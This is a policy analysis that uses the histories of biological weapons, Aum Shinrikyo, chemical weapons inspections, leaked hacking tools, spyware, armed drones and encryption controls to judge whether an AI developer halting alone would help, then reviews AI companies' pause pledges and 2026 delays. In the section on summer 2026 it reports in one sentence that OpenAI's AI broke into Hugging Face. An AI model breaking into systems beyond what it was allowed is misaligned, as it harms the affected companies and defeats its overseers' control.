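On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons, which spread bacteria, viruses or toxins to harm people, livestock or crops. He did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same. Over the next few years the United States destroyed its stocks and converted its facilities to other uses. This is the closest precedent for a unilateral halt by a leader. At first sight it went as opponents of an AI halt would predict, because the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in the world.

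### Why Nixon stopped

Officials had treated biological and chemical weapons as a single subject until Nixon's order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), separated them. The United States kept its chemical and nuclear weapons and continued research on defences against disease.

Officials said biological weapons had little military use, but secret American field trials had shown that they could kill on a huge scale. *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a book about the programme, finds another motive more plausible. Defence planners feared that hostile poor countries would acquire germ weapons as a cheap answer to America's nuclear arsenal. The two reasons are compatible, since a country with thousands of nuclear weapons gains little from another means of mass killing and loses a lot if its enemies get one. Neither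 Nixon nor his adviser Henry Kissinger mentions the decision in his memoirs, according to the National Security Archive, so historians have to rely on other documents.

The fear about poor countries is close to the counter-claim that a leader who stops leaves hostile actors less to copy.

### A treaty without inspectors

Britain proposed a treaty banning biological weapons, and the Soviet Union dropped its opposition in 1971. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) writes that the United States and the Soviet Union then removed the British draft's ban on research and its provision for on-site inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975.

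The Soviet Union decided to break the Biological Weapons Convention before signing it. Leitenberg dates the decision to the end of 1971. Its expanded weapons programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, many of them run by Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as civilian. Seven or eight factories were ready to produce thousands of tons of biological agents within a year if a major war seemed likely.

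In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the site, and it could take a complaint only to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Western governments did not learn how big the programme was until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its main institutes, defected to Britain. American and British leaders and diplomats then pressed the Soviet government up to 15 times to close it. Mikhail Gorbachev, who knew about the programme, repeatedly denied that it existed. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992 and promised to end it, but left the same officers in charge. Russia also agreed to let American and British inspectors into its military laboratories, then dragged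 out the talks until they ended in 1996. Three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote.

### Did the American halt cause the Soviet expansion?

The Soviet programme began in 1928, when no other country had one, so the American halt can't have caused it. But the halt could explain why the programme grew so much just afterwards.

Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, attributes much of the expansion to Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the Soviet leadership. Soviet biology was far behind the West's, and Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up in genetic engineering. He reportedly said that the Communist Party would never pay for ten new medicines but would fully support one new weapon. In 1970 or early 1971, according to Pasechnik, he wrote to the party's Central Committee that national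 defence required biological weapons made with the new methods. He probably also argued that the Americans were likely to make such weapons.

His case therefore depended on the United States continuing its weapons programme rather than having stopped it. Soviet intelligence helped by exaggerating American programmes, and the secret police told scientists that the Americans were still making biological weapons. A Soviet delegation toured the former American weapons laboratories in August 1972 and complained that the visit was superficial, but the decision had already been made in Moscow.

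The United States had encouraged the suspicion. The FBI and the army had been feeding Soviet intelligence false information through a double agent, including claims after November 1969 that a secret American programme was continuing. Officials stopped the messages in mid-1971. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history of the Soviet programme as saying that the deception may have led to a massive expansion of work on anthrax. Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both claims could be true, since the deception might have enlarged one part of a programme that Soviet leaders wanted anyway. The party documents that Leitenberg has seen date from 1986 to 1992, too late to settle what the leadership believed in 1971. Those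 from the time of the decision are still secret.

Zilinskas also describes a Soviet motive that supports the objection to a halt. Secret biological weapons would have given the Soviet Union an advantage because rivals could not prepare for them, and the advantage was presumably larger if the Americans had given up their own. But some Soviet officers thought biological weapons were useless, and Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision may have strengthened their case.

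Nixon's halt looks like a minor cause of the Soviet program, since Ovchinnikov could have made the same argument with better evidence if the United States had continued. The halt failed to restrain the Soviet Union partly because Soviet officials either didn't believe in it or found it useful to pretend not to.

After the halt, the Soviet programme could still draw on published research. Leitenberg notes that nearly all its lines of research after 1972 followed earlier American ones, which Soviet scientists could study in books and carelessly published military reports. The new genetic methods came from open civilian science, which nobody had halted. Even so, in 1990 the Soviet stockpile still consisted of strains without genetic modification.

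### What stopping cost the United States

The halt seems to have done the United States very little harm. Soviet biological weapons were carried by medium bombers, which could not reach the American mainland outside Alaska, and Leitenberg found no evidence of the long-range missile warheads that other writers have described. Europe and China were in more danger. Zilinskas thinks NATO countries were badly prepared for a biological attack, and it is partly luck that no war tested this.

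American biological weapons would not have protected Europeans from Soviet ones. Vaccines, detectors and medicines might have, and the treaty allowed work on all three. The United States could threaten nuclear retaliation to deter an attack. The follower raced and the leader was still right to pause, as in the Subversion outcome of Roussel's model.

Nixon, however, gave up biological weapons that his generals hardly wanted. Advanced AI is very valuable to whoever has it, and if Amodei is right about its value for defence, a developer that stopped would lose protection that the United States kept in 1969.

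The United States also failed to detect the cheating for many years. York's plan to wait and watch relied on bomb tests, which other countries can detect, but a biological weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine factory from the outside. Even a leak that killed dozens of people did not give Western governments proof. If the weapons had been decisive, the United States would have learned too late that it was behind.

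### Who else got the weapons

The Soviet programme employed thousands of people, and the state that paid them collapsed in 1991. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* describes continuing worries that the scientists might work for other countries' weapons programmes, or that thieves might get into the programme's collections of dangerous microbes. Yet Leitenberg concludes that virtually nothing spread from the programme to anyone else. This is evidence against premise 3, that capability passes to hostile actors, though a secret transfer could have escaped notice.

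The best-known leak to an individual attacker came from the United States, which had stopped its biological weapons programme. In late 2001 somebody mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The University of Maryland's *A Review of the Question of WMD Terrorism* attributes the letters to a highly trained researcher at the country's leading biodefence laboratory. The FBI's suspect died before the case against him could be tested at trial. If the FBI was right, the attacker got his skill and materials from defensive work, which the halt had deliberately allowed to continue.

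### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, was the richest non-state group known to have tried to make biological weapons. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the cult should hasten the end of the world. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons and bought a military helicopter from the former Soviet Union. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) uses interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row, to examine why this spending produced so little.

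In 1990 cult members sprayed what they thought was a deadly toxin near American naval bases, an airport and the Japanese parliament. Nobody fell ill, and the police didn't notice. In 1993 they tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, and some birds and pets apparently died, but no people are known to have been hurt. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the cult had most likely never obtained a harmful strain of anthrax or of the bacterium that makes the toxin, and would probably have failed at several later stages if it had. Asahara concluded that American officials talked up bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

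The cult had more success with sarin, a nerve gas. In June 1994 it released the gas in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. On 20 March 1995 members released a hurriedly made batch on the Tokyo underground. That attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the research on the cult, attributed the difference to the kind of skill involved. He said trained chemists can follow a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel" (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The head of Aum's biological work had studied viruses, not bacteria. The cult was also impatient, and fear of the police led it to avoid legitimate suppliers and at one point to dismantle its own laboratories.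 Bleek warns that a more competent group might avoid many of these mistakes.

### Skill that instructions do not convey

Danzig's "feel" is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and can't fully write down. A good baker knows by touch when dough is ready, but a novice with the same recipe often gets it wrong. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, argues that such intangible obstacles held back large state programmes as well as small ones like South Africa's and Aum's. Secrecy makes these obstacles worse because people who hide their work can't freely learn from others. The obstacles may explain why biological weapons spread so little, regardless of what the United States did.

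Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think that safety assessments rely too heavily on this barrier. They point to a Norwegian extremist who carried out difficult chemical work for a bomb, and argue that a model can put into words much of what a technical project needs. When they questioned three models from 2024, all three gave accurate guidance on a task relevant to making dangerous viruses. One of the three, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, is open-weight, so no one can withdraw it.

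But Brent and McKelvey didn't test whether a beginner could carry out the instructions. Hong and colleagues, whose novices got no clear advantage from AI in a real laboratory, suggest that watching a demonstration may teach laboratory skills better than reading text. Zhang and colleagues, whose volunteers worked only on computers, are more worried and think AI may already be lowering the barrier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) takes a middle position, that models can supply some kinds of tacit knowledge.

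Future models may supply more. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) shows that a model can study how experts behave and state rules that the experts follow but cannot explain. That method needs records of experts at work, which are probably scarce for biological weapons but plentiful for ordinary laboratory biology.

AI might help a group like Aum most by making up for its isolation. A cult that is afraid to consult an outside specialist can ask a model running on its own computers. With better advice, Aum would still have been impatient, but it might have learned early on that its material was harmless.

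A halt on training would therefore hinder a future group like Aum only if the next models would teach practical skills much better than today's do. It would not keep such a group from making sarin, which Aum made without any AI.

### A treaty with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, provides for inspections, which the biological treaty does not. Members must declare their chemical weapons and destroy them, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check that they do. Members declared more than 70,000 tonnes in total, and the United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023.

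Syria shows that inspections can miss banned weapons work. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under the threat of air strikes, after a chemical attack near Damascus killed more than 1,000 people by American estimates. It declared weapons at 26 locations, according to Associated Press (2026), but President Bashar al-Assad's government hid part of its programme and tried to mislead inspectors. Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons* reports that the OPCW stripped Syria of its voting rights in 2021 after finding that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine.

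Inspectors reached the hidden weapons only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, some of the type used in the 2013 attack, according to UN Geneva (2026). In August they verified the destruction of 42 bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014.

Inspections did not stop Assad from cheating, but they got rid of the weapons he had declared and gave other governments official findings that he had broken the treaty. The Soviet Union kept its whole biological programme and for years could dismiss every accusation. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the biological treaty, because Syria was a weak state in a civil war with many witnesses, and had joined the chemical treaty under threat of attack. Russia, which faced no such threat, promised access to its military laboratories in 1992 but never fully gave it. China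 and the United States would be at least as able to turn AI inspectors away as Russia was.

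## Hacking tools, spyware, drones and encryption: goods that are easy to copy or buy

A stolen hacking tool works as soon as the thief runs it. Spyware and armed drones are harder to copy, but companies sell them ready to use. AI models are more like these goods than like nuclear weapons, so the history of these goods is a better guide to how fast advanced AI might spread.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue is a program that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote to exploit a flaw in Windows. It let an attacker take over another computer over a network without anyone clicking on anything. The NSA kept the flaw secret for years so it could continue to exploit the flaw.

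Then a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained this and other NSA tools. The NSA told Microsoft but not the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?* Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the tools on 14 April, as Virus Bulletin's *EternalBlue* (2018) recounts. Within weeks, hackers had used one of the tools to infect more than 400,000 computers, according to Check Point Research's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017).

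On 12 May, four weeks after the leak, ransomware called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread by itself between computers. It infected more than 200,000 systems in 150 countries, and British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments and divert ambulances, according to Bad.Technology's *WannaCry Ransomware Shuts Down NHS Hospitals and Hits 200,000 Systems*. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. On 27 June a second program, NotPetya, used the same flaw. It looked like ransomware but permanently destroyed data. The two governments blamed Russia's military. The attack was aimed at Ukraine but also crippled companies around the world, and the White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

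North Korea and Russia had skilled hackers who could have found other flaws, but they did not need to because they could use a tool leaked from the leader, the NSA. This supports the counter-claim that hostile actors have less to take if leaders make fewer dangerous things. The NSA could also have told Microsoft about the flaw years earlier, which would have left the tool of little use by the time it leaked.

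The case also offers some support for premise 4, because the NSA's warning gave defenders a head start. Users had 59 days to install the fix before WannaCry and 105 days before NotPetya, but many didn't. NotPetya could also spread using stolen passwords, so one computer without the fix could endanger others on its network that had it.

EternalBlue became less useful as people patched their computers. Patching doesn't limit a stolen AI model in the same way, because whoever has it can use it to look for new flaws after the old ones are fixed.

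### Spyware for any government that can pay

Secretly breaking into a well-protected phone once required a specialised government agency. Private companies then began selling the ability to other governments. The best known are NSO Group in Israel, which makes Pegasus, and the Intellexa consortium, which sells Predator. Many of NSO's engineers came from Israeli military intelligence and brought its skills to the private market.

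The Record reported in 2023 that more than 80 countries had bought spyware over the previous decade (*More than 80 countries have purchased spyware, British cyber agency warns*). British intelligence now puts the number at about 100, according to *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026). This spread did not require anyone to stop developing spyware. Governments wanted it, and companies, some in democracies, supplied it.

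Some buyers then used the spyware against the sellers' allies. In 2023, journalists reported that Vietnam's government had tried to hack members of the US Congress with Intellexa's tools, according to Newsmax's *Trump Administration Removes Spyware-linked Execs From Sanctions List* (2025).

Expensive spyware can also end up with criminals. In 2025, Google followed Coruna, a set of tools with 23 iPhone exploits, through three groups of users. A customer of a surveillance company was using it in February, suspected Russian spies used it against Ukrainians in July, and by December criminals in China had put it on fake gambling and cryptocurrency websites, according to Help Net Security's *Coruna*. Google doesn't know how the tools changed hands but suspects a second-hand market.

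The security firm iVerify found that Coruna resembled earlier tools made by hackers linked to the US government (The Hacker News, 2026), though the resemblance doesn't prove where it came from. Apple had already fixed most, perhaps all, of the flaws, so the criminals could attack only people with old software. Ten months would be a short time for an advanced AI to pass from a professional customer to a gang, and people would be vulnerable even if they kept their software up to date.

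Another leak was traced to Peter Williams, a manager at an American defence contractor, who stole at least eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker. According to the Justice Department, the components were meant only for the US government and selected allies, and the broker advertises the Russian government as a customer. A judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison (Justice Department, *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*). A leading AI developer that trusts hundreds of employees with its secrets runs the same risk of insider theft.

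### What sanctions and voluntary codes have changed

In November 2021 the United States put the Israeli companies NSO and Candiru on an export blacklist, so American suppliers that asked permission to sell to either company could expect a refusal (Techdirt, *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist*, 2021). Yet Amnesty International found that someone had used NSO's Pegasus spyware against Serbian journalists as late as February 2025 (Apostol, *Spyware Vendor’s Pall Mall Claims Trigger Civil Society Backlash*, 2026). In October 2025 an American judge barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users but cut the punitive damages it owed from $167 million to $4 million (Kovacs, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*, 2025).

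The United States sanctioned seven people linked to the Intellexa consortium in 2024, but lifted the sanctions on three of them at the end of 2025. An American official told Reuters that the three had shown they were separating themselves from the consortium. Intellexa's founder is still under sanctions.

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to get governments and companies to agree on rules for the trade in commercial hacking tools. In April 2025 it produced a code for governments, which 27 countries have signed, and on 11 November 2026 it produced guidelines for companies. Under the guidelines, sellers should vet their customers and stop selling when there is a credible risk of serious misuse, but there are no penalties, according to Martin (2026), *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*. Only 14 of the 43 governments at the conference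 endorsed the guidelines. The United States did, but Israel and India, where important sellers are based, had not joined the process by July.

Campaigners had wanted mandatory kill switches, which would let a seller disable its product after a sale, according to Natalia Krapiva of the campaign group Access Now (Starks, 2026, *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*). A Ukrainian study found little evidence that signing the code for governments had changed any country's behaviour, according to the Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026*.

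The rise from 80 to 100 buyers shows that these measures haven't closed the market, but it doesn't prove that they failed, because a count of countries that have *ever* bought spyware can't fall. The measures have had the most effect where a government or court had power over a particular company, and the least where they relied on sellers' promises.

### Armed drones: who sold to the buyers America refused?

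Armed drones are the best historical case for opponents of a halt. In 1987 the United States and its allies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary agreement to limit the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Members are supposed to refuse almost all exports of systems that can carry more than 500 kilograms over more than 300 kilometres. The limit also covers large drones, which in 1987 looked more like missiles than aircraft. The United States therefore sold armed drones only to a few close allies.

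Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2020), in *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, found that only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones before 2011, and that 18 more countries got them between 2011 and 2019. According to Majalla's reprint of the article, eleven of the 18 bought from China, which isn't a member of the agreement, while the United States exported armed drones only to France. The Center for Public Integrity's summary of a 2018 RAND report gives a different list of American customers (Italy, Spain and Britain), but both lists are very short.

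Turkey then overtook China. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) counts 69 sales of armed drones by the three countries to 40 buyers between 2018 and September 2023:

| Seller | Share of sales | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 65% | 45 |
| China | 26% | 18 |
| United States | 8% | 6 |

By March 2025, 48 countries were operating armed drones of the larger, long-endurance kind, according to Drone Wars UK's *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025).

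### Did refusal spread the drones or change the seller?

Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates asked for American drones, were refused, and bought Chinese ones instead, Defense News (2018) reported. The refusal did little more than change the seller, and the United States lost some influence over the buyers. If it had sold them the drones, it could have stopped supplying spare parts and ammunition to any customer that misused them. China attached fewer conditions to its sales.

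Other customers would probably never have got American drones, but China was willing to sell to them. Nine of China's 11 buyers were not democracies, and The Wire China's *The Drone Dealer* (2021) calls some of them, such as Turkmenistan, pariah states. In *Who's prone to drone?* (2022), Horowitz and colleagues found that from 1994 to 2010, a country's type of government made no significant difference to whether it got armed drones. From 2011 to 2019, non-democracies were significantly more likely to get them, which the researchers attribute to China's entry into the market.

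The best evidence that refusal *caused* some of the spread comes from Turkey. Turkey asked to buy armed Predators in 2008, but the United States offered unarmed Reapers instead, according to RUSI's *Turkey*. Turkey declined and developed its own drones. Its Bayraktar TB2 entered service in 2014 and hit a target with a Turkish missile in a demonstration the next year. In 2016 the head of Turkey's defence procurement thanked the United States for the refusals because "it forced us to develop our own systems" (Daily Sabah, 2016).

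If Turkey would otherwise have gone on buying American drones, the refusal to sell them spread far more drones than it prevented, since Turkey made about 45 of the 69 recent sales. But the procurement chief had reason to portray his own industry as a triumph over American obstruction, and Turkey wanted to depend less on foreign weapons anyway. The TB2 also costs less than $5 million, according to Ifri (2023), so it would have attracted buyers even with American competition.

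The United States loosened its rules on drone exports in July 2020, which gives a partial test of whether American refusals were the main reason countries bought elsewhere. If they were, American sales should have risen and Turkish sales should have fallen. But the United States still rarely exported armed drones, and six more countries bought Turkish TB2s in 2022 alone. The test is only partial because the looser rules did not necessarily make American drones easy to buy. In September 2025 the United States loosened the rules again and began to treat drone exports like those of fighter aircraft. An official said the aim was to stop "ceding that space to Turkey and China" (Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*).

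The American refusal to sell drones may also have limited their spread a little. According to Breaking Defense (2018), RAND concluded that the missile agreement had held back large drones, although sales by non-members had greatly weakened it. Horowitz and colleagues expected looser American rules to speed up the spread overall. But the refusal seems mostly to have changed who sold the drones, and it probably brought Turkey into the market sooner.

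Turkey built the TB2 with some foreign parts. ProPublica found that it contained an Austrian-made engine, an American microchip and a Canadian targeting camera. Canada suspended exports of the camera in October 2020 after the drones appeared in Azerbaijan's war with Armenia, but a German company supplied another camera. When a country refuses to sell the finished product but its allies sell the parts, other countries have a good reason to build their own and the means to do it.

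The United States kept developing and using armed drones, which showed everyone how useful they were, but declined to sell them. The equivalent AI policy would be for a leading developer to keep training models and refuse to sell its best ones, rather than halt development. The drone record is therefore good evidence that other sellers will serve customers a leader turns away, but much weaker evidence about whether followers would advance as fast with no leader ahead of them.

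The sellers mostly supplied governments. Iran, a hostile state, has also supplied militants in Hezbollah, the Houthis and Palestinian Islamic Jihad with drones that explode on their targets. A gang can download an AI model far more easily than it could have bought a TB2.

### Encryption: controlling code that anyone can publish

Encryption scrambles a message so that only the intended reader can unscramble it. The US government treated strong encryption as a munition because its intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. American companies could sell strong encryption at home, but for most of the 1990s they could generally export only products with short keys, often 40 bits long.

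A 40-bit key has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found such a key in three and a half hours by trying values on about 250 computers. The 128-bit keys in American browsers had 2^88 times as many possible values, so finding one the same way would have taken far longer than the age of the universe.

US export controls failed to keep strong encryption inside the country. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Customs officials investigated Zimmermann for about three years and then dropped the case. The rules restricted software but not books, so supporters printed the code of a later version, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University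 had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The US government gave up most of the controls in January 2000. Later that year it chose a design by two Belgians as its new encryption standard.

The controls did work on people who weren't trying to get round them. Most users abroad relied on their browser's built-in encryption, which was weak for years, while anyone with something to hide could download PGP. So the rules weakened ordinary people's security and hardly hindered criminals or hostile governments. The policy still caused harm after it ended, because many browsers and websites could be tricked into using the weak keys of the 1990s, as researchers showed in 2015.

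Nobody can recall the copies of a published AI model, just as nobody could recall the copies of PGP. But a good programmer with an ordinary computer could write strong encryption from published mathematics, and nobody can train a frontier model that way. The failure of encryption controls is therefore a strong argument that governments can't contain models after release, but a weak argument that they can't limit who trains them.

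### The weapons cases compared

Other suppliers most clearly filled the gap with drones and encryption, which the United States kept making but refused to sell. When countries stopped making a weapon themselves, as Sweden and the United States did, their stopping seems to have contributed little or nothing to its spread. In most of the other cases, no leading developer had held back before the technology spread. The comparison probably makes spread look more common than it is, because people write more about weapons that spread than about ones that didn't.

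| Case | Who held back | Who got or kept the capability | How fast | Route | How like AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Nobody, though some physicists kept results secret | Soviet Union | Four years after the first American test | Own work and spying | Slightly: a design was not enough without plutonium |
| Hydrogen bomb | Nobody; Truman rejected the advice to wait | Soviet Union | Three years after the United States | Own work, perhaps prompted by American tests | Partly: a race between two leading states |
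| Swedish nuclear research | Sweden | Nobody as a result | – | – | Slightly: Sweden was not a leader |
| Khan's network | Nobody; the programmes it copied continued | Pakistan, Iran, North Korea and Libya, which never built a bomb | Years to decades | Theft, then sales | Partly: stolen designs, but scarce materials |
| Biological weapons | United States, from 1969 | Soviet Union, which already had a programme | Decided on a secret expansion by the end of 1971 | Own work and published research | Fairly: hard to inspect, but of less use to its owner |
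| Anthrax letters | United States had kept only defensive research | Probably one American researcher | 32 years after the halt | Insider access | Partly: permitted work can still leak |
| Chemical weapons treaty | Treaty members | Syria, which hid some of its weapons | Hidden for about 11 years | Kept its own stock | Partly: shows what inspectors can miss |
| Aum's sarin | No leader whose restraint mattered | A cult | First deadly attack in 1994 | Made its own | Slightly: needed chemists and materials |
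| EternalBlue | Nobody | North Korea, then Russia | Four weeks after the leak | Theft and publication | Closely, but repairs made it less useful |
| Spyware | Nobody | About 100 governments | More than 80 within a decade | Purchase | Closely: resembles access to a closed model |
| Coruna | Nobody | Suspected Russian spies, then criminals | Ten months between the first and last known users | Unknown, perhaps resale | Closely, but most of the flaws already had fixes |
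| Armed drones | United States, on exports only | Buyers from China and Turkey | 18 new countries in nine years | Purchase or own work | Partly: like refusing to sell a model, not like a halt |
| Encryption | United States, on exports only | Users and companies abroad | Soon after PGP's release | Download or own work | Closely for published models, slightly for training new ones |

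## Stopping alone, on conditions or together

No leading AI developer has stopped, but most have said under what conditions they would, and in autumn 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each held back new models. Rivals' responses to such steps are the most direct evidence on premise 1, that others continue.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic sorted models into levels by how much harm they could do, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. It committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever it could not meet the safeguards a new level required. Anthropic added in a footnote that it would not be acceptable for its models to pose a catastrophic risk just because other companies' models did.

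The pledge always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes how it grew. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was on course to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy let it do so if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

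Competitors copied the pledge only in part. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months, which Anthropic counts as a success. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025 only 12 companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). None of the 12 is Chinese. Nine had conditions for stopping a release, and eight had conditions for stopping development. Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI, for example, had conditions only for stopping a release.

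A company loses little by promising to pause unless it has to keep the promise, and Anthropic never stopped training under the pledge. So we don't know whether the rivals that copied the written commitment would also copy a pause.

Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. It said that it feared falling behind and that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic also had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could force it to pause.

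Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But he admits that readers could easily think the company was committing to keep them whatever other developers did.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could do or greatly speed up the work of large research teams. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will delay until its precautions are at least as good as theirs.

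Neither promise applies when several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is the situation that opponents of a halt describe. We also can't learn from the promises how rivals would react if Anthropic stopped first, because Anthropic would stop only if it was far ahead or its rivals were already careful. Williams and Freund were particularly concerned at first by the loss of the pledge, though less than others were, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

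### The pacing plan and the first delays

Pressure to slow down grew in the summer of 2026. The Free Beacon reports that thousands of AI company employees signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other developers soon disclosed similar break-ins.

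In September Amodei published his plan for pacing. It has three steps:

1. Companies let outside evaluators work inside them with nearly the same access as employees.
2. Democratic governments and the industry together control the pace of development.
3. The United States seeks agreement with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls.

OpenAI and Musk endorsed Amodei's call, according to The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving*. Without waiting for anyone else, Anthropic committed to the first step, letting evaluators in, and has begun working with them. Amodei writes that a White House document, the Accord on Super Intelligence, recommends similar steps for the whole industry. This is some evidence that others will adopt a precaution after a leader does, but letting evaluators in doesn't require a company to give up any of its lead.

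During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House announced steps towards a hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help each country learn of accidents in the other, but it wouldn't oblige either to slow down. Beijing's proposed export ban on AI capable of serious cyberattacks led several Chinese developers to limit what they released. That proposal concerned China's own models, so it doesn't show how Beijing would respond to an American halt.

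On 28 September OpenAI stopped the rollout of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Its competitors Anthropic and Moonshot kept releasing models. Anthropic updated its best models, Mythos and Fable, during the autumn, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. But OpenAI had stopped only one release, not training, and the other companies had presumably planned theirs long before.

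Anthropic went further on 30 November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports three measures:

- Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models.
- It moved the start of its next model's training from November to January, a delay of six weeks.
- It will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models.

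Anthropic used the delay to move technical staff to safety and security work and to set up computing systems that better protect its weights. It also fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if not satisfied with its progress by January. In this report's terms, the delay is pacing and a stop to releases, not a halt, because Anthropic's research continues.

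### A request to stop one kind of research

The US government has reportedly asked for something narrower. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, The New York Times reported in early December that the National Security Agency had asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found.

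In their joint statement of 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, opposes slowing such research because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

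Goldwasser applies premise 2 to a single field, where it is stronger than for AI development in general. Someone who learns of a new attack on an encryption system can often use it without a large data centre, and defenders need time to replace the system. But a rival would first need a model good enough to find the attack, so the lag still provides some protection. The request has an advantage over a general halt because the government knows which two companies to ask. But it would not stop a Chinese developer whose models could make the same discoveries.

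### How little a few weeks can show

Anthropic had announced its delay only five days before the joint statement on cryptography. Training a large model takes months, so a rival's decision on 1 December to copy the delay, or to take advantage of it, would have had little visible effect by the time of the statement.

Small effects would also be hard to measure. The measured lag grows every day until a follower releases a better model, and estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models differ by several months. If Anthropic's six-week delay changed its competitors' progress by a week or two, nobody could tell from test scores.

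The record since 2023 is therefore consistent with premise 1 but barely tests it. Rivals have copied policies and praised the idea of slowing down, but they have kept training. No leader has stopped training for long, so rivals have had little chance to respond by stopping too.

### Scott Alexander's case against stopping alone

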